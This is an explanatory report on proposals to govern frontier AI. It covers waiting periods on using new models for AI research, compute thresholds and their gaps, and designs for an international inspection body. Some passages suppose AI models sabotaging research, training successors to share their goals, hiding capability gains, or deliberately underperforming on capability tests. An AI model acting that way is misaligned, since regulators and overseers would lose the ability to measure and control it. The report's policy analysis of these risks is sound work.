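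Fist and Khan describe an experiment that provides some evidence about open-ended work. Anthropic's models had to propose and test ideas about an unsolved problem in AI safety. They achieved a 97 per cent improvement, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days.

AI clearly does a growing share of AI research, but it is less clear how much this speeds up overall progress. OpenAI also reported that its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure counts the time agents spend running, not the discoveries they make. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation.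 Fist and Khan note that Epoch AI's independent index of capabilities showed no recent acceleration as of August. Both could be right, since faster research inside a company would show up in an outside index only once it had produced a model that outsiders could test.

### How a speed limit would work

Daniel Kokotajlo, author of the AI 2027 scenario, wants a verified agreement between the United States and China that would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes progress continuing at closer to its historic pace under this plan, with superintelligence arriving around 2040. Inspectors would need a reliable measure of progress to enforce that pace directly. With a waiting period, they could rely at least partly on elapsed time instead.

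In his November essay, Amodei describes AI's role in building AI as a spectrum, from routine help with code to full recursive self-improvement. To draw a line between the two ends, he proposes a legally required wait whenever a company develops a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. For the first 60 to 90 days, nobody could use that model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day version.

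The rule delays only one use of the new model. The company could sell the model immediately, and its researchers could keep working with older models. The AI Futures Project, which suggests a longer wait of perhaps nine months, likes that the public would probably get each model before the company's researchers could use it to build the next one. The wait also delays when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals, and gives evaluators time to find out whether the model might try.

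The law would have to define what starts the waiting period. The AI Futures Project would count from the end of training, but developers may continue post-training a model long after they begin using it. If only a significant gain in capability triggered a wait, a company could divide one large improvement into several small ones. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that had completed a wait, rather than with the previous version. But a model that hid its improvement would still never trigger a wait under any rule that depends on a significant gain. The AI Futures Project's rule avoids this problem because it applies to every model based on its age, regardless of capability.

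Defining the forbidden use is probably harder. A researcher who asks the new model to write training code is plainly using it to improve its successor. But the model could also write practice problems for the successor, grade its answers, or make the chips run slightly faster. Amodei calls some work of this kind mundane, and AI companies have used models for it for years, but it all helps produce a better model. Taken literally, his rule would bar the new model from all such work during the wait, although older models could still do it.

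Indirect use needs a rule too. A company might train an older model on the new one's answers and then use the older model for research. Or it might release the new model, and a competitor might use it for its own research. The law would have to cover both cases, so it could not bind only the company that built the model.

Safety research raises the opposite problem, since developers may want their best model to test itself or look for flaws in their security. Anthropic's voluntary wait exempts safety and security work, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. The AI Futures Project would prefer to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. It suggests regulators could instead allow safety research only on the share of compute whose results a company has to publish. Either way, auditors would have to examine what a model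 did and decide whether it counted as AI research. The project thinks they could do this after some trial and error.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models remain before humans lose the ability to stop them. He multiplies this by Anthropic's 14 days and gets less than three months, which he considers absurdly little. The legal proposal's 60 to 90 days would give about 12 to 18 months. This calculation assumes that all progress stops during each wait, but researchers would keep working with older models.

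Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gets much lower figures from a model of AI progress. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these numbers are very uncertain. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

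The rule would have the largest effect if AI progress became very fast. A 90-day-old model is far out of date when capabilities are improving quickly, but only slightly behind when they are improving slowly. Someone who doubts that recursive self-improvement will happen should therefore expect the rule to be only a small burden. The AI Futures Project estimates that a fixed cap on research compute would delay progress mostly at lower levels of capability, when the danger is smaller, so a cap is less well targeted.

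### Which limits governments might accept

In his September essay, Amodei ranked several possible international agreements by how hard they would be to reach. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports three of them, starting with the easiest:

1. Ban a few narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons.
2. Require tests before release for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, possibly through a global standards body.
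3. Set a speed limit on AI models that can develop improved versions of themselves.

Amodei argues that even under a speed limit, a country would lose relatively little strategic advantage, because progress would slow from extremely fast to somewhat fast. He compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with a deterrent.

The ranking seems plausible as a guide to what governments would give up, but the easiest agreement does the least to prevent loss of control. The ranking is also a poor guide to which limits governments could verify. Satellite photographs, which can reveal missile silos, can't show which model wrote a piece of training code. Checking a speed limit would require people inside the companies, and Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key step for verifying any promise about pace. That leaves open whether the United States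 and China would admit each other's evaluators or trust somebody else's.

### One model under several limits

Suppose a company trains a model called Wren on a modest cluster for several months, using 90 per cent of the compute that a treaty allows. Thanks to better algorithms and extensive post-training, Wren is excellent at AI research and at breaking into computers.

Wren complies with the compute cap and with a limit on cluster size. It fails a capability test for hacking, unless it underperforms on the test. Under Aguirre's approach, the result depends on how people use it. Wren might be acceptable as an adviser if a person reviews every suggestion, but not as an unsupervised agent. Wren crosses no red line until somebody misuses it or it does something forbidden. Under Amodei's waiting period, the company could sell Wren at once but would have to wait 90 days before using it to build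 a successor.

A treaty could combine several limits so that each covers some of the others' gaps. Leicht would use input limits, safety standards and speed limits in sequence. The AI Futures Project would also begin with whatever is simplest to enforce and move to more precise rules as auditors gained experience. This seems sensible, because the rules most closely tied to danger need evaluators and tests that governments do not yet have.

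| What the limit applies to | How closely it tracks danger | How easily outsiders can check it | How much harmless work it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely, and less so as algorithms improve | Fairly easily, from chips and their running time | Some: large models built for safe purposes |
| Chip clusters and data centres | Very loosely: a small cluster can complete a large run slowly | Most easily: big sites are hard to hide | A lot, including everyday inference |
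| Measured capabilities | Closely, if tests bring out everything a model can do | With difficulty: evaluators need deep access, and models may underperform | Little |
| Kinds of system | Closely for loss of control, less so for misuse | With difficulty: users can turn a chatbot into an agent | A lot: general-purpose agents are already on sale |
| Uses and behaviours | Closely for the harms on the list, poorly for others | With difficulty: secret uses stay hidden, and behaviours may appear too late | Very little |
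| Rate of progress, through a waiting period | Closely for runaway AI research, poorly for harm from a model already in use | With difficulty: evaluators must see what each model is working on | Some: AI research that needs the newest model |

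## Setting a compute threshold and keeping it effective

Governments that decided to limit training compute would have to agree on a threshold, which should be high enough to leave ordinary computing alone and low enough to prevent a dangerous model. The compute a planned training run will use is easy to calculate, but nobody can yet calculate how much a dangerous model would need, and that amount falls as methods improve.

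### From model size to chips and days

Before a training run starts, a developer can estimate its compute with the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training text. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

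A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only that fraction. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ in the MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

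Converting a threshold into time requires knowing how fast the chips run. Nvidia's H100, which the MIRI draft uses as its unit, can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In a real training run, chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the table assumes about 400 trillion useful operations per second, or 40 per cent of the maximum.

| Number of H100s | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
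|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |

The largest cluster that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored is 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that this cluster would take 730 days to reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP if the chips ran at full speed throughout. In practice, it would take almost five years. A company with 100,000 chips could reach the ceiling in several hours.

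The parties would also have to agree on what to count. Many chips can do about twice as many operations per second with less precise, 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. If a treaty counted two 8-bit operations as one 16-bit operation, developers could switch to 8-bit training and do twice as many operations under the same cap. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the raw number of operations. Their definition of a training run also includes large searches for good training settings if the searches update a model's parameters.

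### Why the proposals differ by a factor of a thousand

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through hardware and finds that four specify thresholds. These four limit total compute, the speed of a cluster or model, or both. They differ in whether crossing a threshold breaks the rules or only brings in a regulator.

| Proposal | Ban on totals above | Oversight of totals above | Ban on speeds above | Oversight of speeds above |
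|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² FLOP | None | 16 H100s, about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second |
| Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |
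| Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |

The second row is less certain than the others because Koopmanschap and Barten class the 10²⁵ threshold as a ban, while Al Ramiah and colleagues say regulatory proposals often cite it as a trigger for closer scrutiny.

Ideally, negotiators would find out how much compute makes a model dangerous and set the threshold for a ban below that amount. Scaling laws are formulas that relate training compute to a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, but MIRI gives two reasons why they cannot give negotiators this threshold. Nobody knows which loss corresponds to which ability, so a regulator who could predict a model's loss still would not know whether the model could do AI research or help design a pathogen. The formulas also assume that algorithms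 and data quality stay the same, and both are improving rapidly.

The proposals therefore differ mostly in how they deal with this ignorance. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the driver should brake hard. It set its ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the training compute of the best models of 2025. It did not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense, but chose a lower ceiling partly because it expected one or two more years of progress before any agreement took effect. MIRI accepts that this is still a gamble, since the ceiling works only if 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to build superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the agreement starts.

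Aguirre's ban has the narrower purpose of stopping runaway progress to superintelligence. He would manage powerful systems below that level through legal liability, safety standards and licences. He chose 10²⁷ FLOP partly because it was larger than any training run at the time. He concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent human-level AI powerful enough to cause serious disruption unless the limit is quite low. A government relying on a ban alone for safety would therefore have little reason to choose his threshold.

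Miotti has supported caps at both ends of the range. He co-wrote *Taking control* (2023), which recommended a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and described that as around the size of ChatGPT. He later supported a cap of 10²⁷ as part of a broader plan that would require licences from 10²⁵ upwards. Aguirre describes that plan as sending all frontier development through a single international body, so companies would still face restrictions below the higher cap.

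### Where existing models fall

A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would cover many models that people already use. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the 6ND rule. That exceeds only the lower two of the table's four limits.

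Developers of the leading closed models often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders cannot say with confidence whether any of the models of late 2026 exceed 10²⁷. A developer with a million H100s could now reach that amount in 29 days, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

Compute is only a rough proxy for danger, because a model trained on bad data with old methods can be less capable than one trained with less compute. Small specialised models can also be dangerous, so the 2023 American executive order on AI, now rescinded, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations for most models but at only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

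The MIRI draft would let its technical body exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology from the compute ceiling, so that the ban would block fewer large but harmless projects. But the body would then have to judge each project's purpose, and a simple numerical limit was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

### Thresholds already in law

Existing laws use compute thresholds to impose duties, not to ban training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, supports using them this way, as a first filter to select models for closer scrutiny.

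The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but it may keep training larger models. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, the Commission can demand information, examine models and order corrective measures. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

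So far the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown* reports that the office planned to continue these discussions after August and possibly intensify them. Legislators have delayed other parts of the act, including its rules on high-risk uses of AI. Those rules will now apply from December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

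California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts a developer's later fine-tuning toward the total. It mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for future policy. Companies decide how to manage their risks but must disclose what they do, and the state checks their claims.

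New York's RAISE Act uses the same number, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank. *Regulating the Frontier* describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

Congress may override these state laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House proposal from June to do so. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state laws, but would let the federal government block unsafe models. That power would go well beyond the disclosure the states require.

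A compute threshold that only triggers duties can be quite inaccurate without doing much harm. If a harmless model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP in Europe, its developer has to do extra paperwork. If a dangerous model stays below that threshold, the Commission can still classify it as a systemic risk on other grounds. Under a ban, the same mistakes would block a useful model or could let somebody build a dangerous one. Regulators' experience with these laws will help them count compute, but it won't help them much in deciding where to set the threshold for a ban.

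### How a fixed threshold loses its effect

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, a cap of T FLOP allows a model as capable as one that takes T × rᵗ FLOP to train today. With the threefold yearly decline that Scher and colleagues cite, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow what now takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years.

The same formula shows the advantage of a low cap. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. A cap at 10²⁷ would provide no margin, while one at 10²⁴ would keep that model out of reach for a little over six years.

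Compute needs may be falling much faster than threefold a year. MIRI writes that more recent data appear to show a much faster trend, though it gives no figure. If needs fell tenfold each year, the margin in this example would last only three years. AI systems that speed up research could also make needs fall faster.

Faster hardware makes any given amount of compute cheaper and easier to hide, though it does not let a developer do more under a cap on total FLOP. Aguirre cites a historical trend in which the cost of the same performance fell by about 30 per cent a year. If that continues, he warns, ordinary consumer chips may eventually overlap with the chips a treaty needs to control.

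#### Post-training

Post-training can make an existing model much more capable. DeepSeek, for example, used it to turn V3 into its reasoning model R1. If a treaty restricted only new models, developers could keep improving the ones that already exceeded the cap. Many of these have open weights, so governments could not recall them.

The rule would also have to add up the compute used in separate runs. Otherwise, a developer could post-train a model eleven times, using 9 × 10²² FLOP each time, and add almost 10²⁴ FLOP without exceeding a limit of 10²³ FLOP on a single run.

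#### Distillation

In distillation, a smaller model learns from the answers of a larger one. Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters trains on 2 trillion tokens written by a model with 400 billion parameters. By the 6ND rule, training the small model takes about 10²³ FLOP. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating text is inference, so a rule that counts only training would miss more than nine-tenths of the project's compute.

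Distillation mostly passes on abilities that another model already has, so it is a bigger problem for preventing misuse than for preventing superintelligence, unless developers use the large model to create training material that improves on its own work. New York legislators anticipated the problem in the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025, which also covered expensive models distilled from frontier models.

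#### Heavy inference

Models can often solve harder problems if they reason for longer before answering, or if many copies work together. A cap on training doesn't limit either. Scher and colleagues see OpenAI's reasoning models as an early sign that AI development may come to depend less on huge training runs. They warn that the agreement they propose would be less effective if governments delayed it.

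Aguirre would address this by limiting how fast a connected AI system can run, but his limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second is very high. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the limit would allow about 700 million tokens per second, enough for roughly 70 million copies to write at ten tokens per second each. Larger models would reach the limit with far fewer copies, but it would still allow a very large workforce of AI agents.

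#### Training at many sites

A developer could also divide a large run among clusters that are each too small to attract attention. Moving data between distant sites used to make this impractical. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which large-scale training achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the connection speed earlier methods required.

A single group of 16 H100s would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but 63 such groups would take about a month if they could work together efficiently. The MIRI draft would treat them as one cluster if they were networked for that purpose, and it limits each unmonitored group's memory to make such a project harder. Inspectors would still have to discover that the groups were cooperating.

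### Updating the number and adding other limits

The obvious response to better algorithms is to lower the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel do this regularly, guided by a broad set of capability tests. If a model matched an earlier one's results with a quarter of the compute, the panel could cut the threshold to a quarter of its previous level. They also want a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. In the EU, the Commission can update the threshold quickly, without going through the full legislative process.

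A falling threshold soon becomes difficult to enforce. To offset a threefold yearly improvement, governments would have to lower a ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²² FLOP after three years. After a little more than four years it would reach 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in 18 days. A limit of 16 H100s on unmonitored clusters would also have to fall, to less than one after three years, so inspectors would be looking for single chips.

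Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as thresholds are lowered, the first part of enforcement to fail will be finding hidden chips. In their analysis, outsiders can usually find sites with around 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them, but as sites get smaller, they quickly become hard to tell from ordinary buildings. At the speeds assumed here, a site with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. A site that satellites might miss could therefore reach even MIRI's initial ceiling.

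A separate cap on post-training closes an important gap, and the MIRI draft sets one at 10²³ FLOP for existing models. This cap is easier to evade than the main one because it involves much less compute. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach it in about six months, and could start from an open-weight model trained with far more compute than the ceiling for new training allows. Lowering the post-training cap would not help with such secret work unless governments also monitored smaller clusters.

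Capability tests can catch some of what a compute count misses, such as a small distilled model with dangerous skills. Al Ramiah and colleagues would not rely on them as the main trigger, because evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of. The MIRI draft uses them as a backstop, so that its technical body could pause a monitored run if the model showed worrying abilities, and could adjust the thresholds based on what it learned from these models. This seems the best use of tests in a treaty based on compute, although a model that deliberately underperformed could get past both checks.

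Regulators could also apply rules to developers rather than to individual models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes covering any developer whose yearly spending on AI research, or total compute, passes a certain level. A company could not avoid these rules by splitting its compute between experiments, distillation and post-training. The rules would work well for the few companies that spend enormous sums, but would miss a small newcomer with a much more efficient method.

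Such a newcomer is the hardest case for any compute threshold. One commenter on MIRI's explanation of its numbers thought 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 could perform that many operations in about three days. The commenter thought a limit that low would be very impractical to enforce, and argued that any plan should avoid depending on one.

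## Designing the international oversight body

Whatever governments choose to limit, someone has to set the exact numbers, check that everyone keeps to them, and change them as AI improves. Governments could give an international body all of these jobs or only let it advise them. They would also have to decide who belongs to the body, how it votes, who staffs and funds it, which secrets its staff may see, and who hears complaints against it.

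### What the body would do

An oversight body could give scientific advice, set standards, license models, inspect data centres, punish violators or do AI research itself. Governments can ignore advice, but they would give up much more control by accepting licensing and inspection, since outsiders could then enter their data centres and forbid a training run.

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, group these jobs into four possible institutions:

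- A Commission on Frontier AI would help experts agree on what AI can do and how dangerous it is, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and give poorer countries access to it, much as Gavi does with vaccines.
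- An AI Safety Project would bring researchers, chips and models together for safety research, in the way that CERN brings physicists together around its particle accelerators.

Only the governance organisation could enforce a capability limit, but the commission could supply evidence about where to set it, and the collaborative could reward countries that accepted it.

Each has its own difficulties. Ho and colleagues point out that 234 scientists drew on 14,000 papers for a recent climate assessment, while there is much less research on the risks of advanced AI. The collaborative might spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones. The safety project would need access to companies' best models, and it might draw safety researchers away from those companies.

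### Nuclear and chemical inspectors

Many proposals start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material into bombs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a plan by Belfield that includes an International AI Agency of this kind. The plan also includes national rules based on compute, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies to develop frontier AI.

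The IAEA's record in Iraq shows how an inspectorate can fail. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, but before 1991 the inspectors mostly checked the material and sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site they had visited regularly.

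The UN Security Council then gave inspectors sweeping access in Iraq, and they dismantled its nuclear programme. In 1997, the IAEA adopted a model protocol that lets its inspectors look for undeclared activities in other countries, though each country chooses whether to accept it. Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and reported the following March that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway, and their own searches later confirmed the inspectors' finding.

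An AI inspectorate would need the power to look for undeclared chips from the beginning. Even if it did its job well, it could still fail to restrain a powerful government. Its task would differ from the IAEA's in two ways. Inspectors can pick up traces of enriched uranium by wiping a surface with a cloth, but a training run leaves no such residue. Ansari also finds that the technology a treaty would need most, such as chips that record how much computing they have done, is the least mature.

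The IAEA also has a political advantage that an AI body would lack. It mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers all want to keep it that way. An AI inspectorate would have to inspect the United States and China, the two countries with the most to hide from each other.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent in that respect, because it applies equally to the great powers. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has worked since 1997 in American and Russian weapons depots and private chemical plants. By July 2023, it had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared.

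The OPCW has been less successful with undeclared weapons. Any member can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member's territory, but none has ever done so. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, yet OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. Also in 2017, Russia used its Security Council veto to end a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW that had blamed Syria for chemical attacks. OPCW members got around the veto in 2018, when a majority voted to let the organisation name culprits itself.

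The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that great powers will accept foreign inspectors on their own soil. However, by the 1990s they saw little military value in chemical weapons, so they gave up little by agreeing to ban them. By contrast, governments expect AI to bring them wealth and military strength.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Each government would license and inspect its own developers, and the organisation would check that the government's rules met an agreed minimum and that the government enforced them. One version would require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for companies that use large amounts of compute, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Small countries could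 ask the organisation to inspect companies on their behalf.

The design comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and the United States can ban airlines from countries that fall short. Under the AI version, certified countries would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

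To be certified, a country might also have to write these trade rules into its own law. Governments are often reluctant to punish a violator and hope that another government will do it. If the rules were already law, they would have to act to avoid punishing one. Trager and colleagues accept that the arrangement could break down if an important market left.

Certification keeps foreign inspectors out of the leading laboratories, which protects commercial secrets but weakens the check, because American officials would inspect American companies and Chinese officials would inspect Chinese ones. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, remarked that people might trust a lift less if the sign inside said the building's owner had inspected it. The aviation model works partly because no government wants its airliners to crash, whereas a government might hope to gain from letting its best AI company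 cheat. The proposal also leaves out military and intelligence systems, on the grounds that arms control will be slower and harder to agree.

Certifiers would also struggle to compare national laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the jurisdictions regulate similar subjects in similar terms but differ in almost everything else. Seventeen define which models their rules cover, but only the European Union and South Korea include a numerical threshold. A certifier could judge laws by their results instead of their wording. The Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering, already assesses countries against eleven intended outcomes.

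### One laboratory for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes allowing only one institution in the world to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Member countries would ban everyone else from training runs above a compute threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ FLOP.

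The consortium would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs it could prove safe. It would build more capable models only after it succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its first products would be narrow scientific tools, which it could share with all members at little cost.

The proposal compares the consortium, MAGIC, to CERN, where countries share equipment that few could afford alone. But CERN publishes its results and does no military work. MAGIC's researchers would work in separate groups on computers cut off from the internet, and could go to prison for leaking secrets.

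The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a closer match. Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as evidence that large projects can keep secrets, since it employed 130,000 people at its peak without the public learning what it was for. But Soviet spies learned a great deal about it, including the design of the plutonium bomb. A leak from MAGIC could be just as serious. If its researchers found a way to make small models as capable as large ones, someone who obtained the method could use it to make the largest models much more capable.

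If governments ban large training runs because nobody knows how to control the resulting models, a multinational laboratory exempt from the ban wouldn't know how to control them either. Supporters can reply that a laboratory without competitors would have no reason to hurry. The exemption makes sense if the main danger comes from developers racing each other, but not if any sufficiently capable model would be dangerous whoever built it. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many independent groups, and they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise.

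*Taking control* also proposes making the consortium responsible for preventing others from building advanced AI illegally. The consortium would then enforce a ban that protected its own monopoly. The United States once had one commission that promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it in 1974 after years of complaints that it was too lenient. A joint laboratory would need a separate inspectorate for the same reason.

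Governments considered a similar monopoly at the start of the nuclear age. In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production, starting with the mines. No country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working.

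The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. At the end of the year, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The Baruch Plan failed largely because each side would have had to take a risk before it could trust the other. A joint AI laboratory could fail in the same way if the leading country kept its best models while its rivals submitted to inspection. But a bargain today would be less lopsided, because both the United States and China can already build advanced AI, whereas only the United States had the bomb in 1946.

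### A coalition led by two rivals

MIRI's draft agreement addresses the veto problem by giving both rivals, the United States and China, a veto. As the first members of its Executive Council, they would set policy, adopt the budget and choose a Director-General to run the technical body.

A developer planning one of the larger permitted training runs would have to show the oversight body all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both be on site, and each would have to approve the run in writing before it could start.

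MIRI also has a version with similar restrictions on AI but much broader membership and a very different distribution of power. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency in which every member country would have a vote.

| | Scher and colleagues | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
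|---|---|---|
| Council members | The United States and China at first | The Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected countries |
| Ordinary decisions | Both members must agree | A majority |
| Approving a challenge inspection | Both members must agree | A majority |
| Who pays | Council members | All members, on a scale derived from UN dues |
| Details of declared training runs | The United States and China receive them | The agency keeps them confidential unless it finds a violation |
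| Amending the treaty | Council members must agree | No member may object |

### Members and votes

A body with few members can decide quickly, but the countries it leaves out have less reason to obey it. Ho and colleagues suggest that small groups of leading or like-minded countries might have to deal with urgent risks first, but warn that this could make it harder to recruit others later.

The leading countries may refuse to join unless they have extra influence. Trager and colleagues list three ways to provide it: weighted votes, permanent seats, and decisions by consensus, which in practice favour the powerful. They also like the IAEA's approach of reserving board seats for the ten countries currently most advanced in nuclear technology, so that a country can gain or lose its seat as its abilities change. An AI body could do the same, which might avoid the Security Council's problem of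 having permanent members chosen in 1945.

The choice of voting rule matters most for inspections. Under the two-country draft, either government could block a challenge inspection of its own territory. MIRI says it modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. An AI treaty could copy that rule, although the United States and China might then refuse to sign.

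The two-country draft partly makes up for the veto by relying on each side's intelligence agencies and giving both governments everything the technical body learns, so either could discover a violation without an inspection. Smaller countries would have no such protection if the two governments colluded or agreed to overlook each other's violations.

Taiwan presents a special problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China claims it. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet allows IAEA inspections through a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips. China tolerates the nuclear arrangement, but Taiwan's chip factories matter far more to China and the United States than its nuclear facilities do.

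### Staff, money and secrets

Governments can influence an international body through its staff. In 2002, the United States led a successful campaign to remove the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani, during his second term. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get his job back. In MIRI's two-country draft, the Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, and the two governments can agree to end it at any time. The book's draft requires a two-thirds council vote to remove the Director-General, which makes removal harder but still possible.

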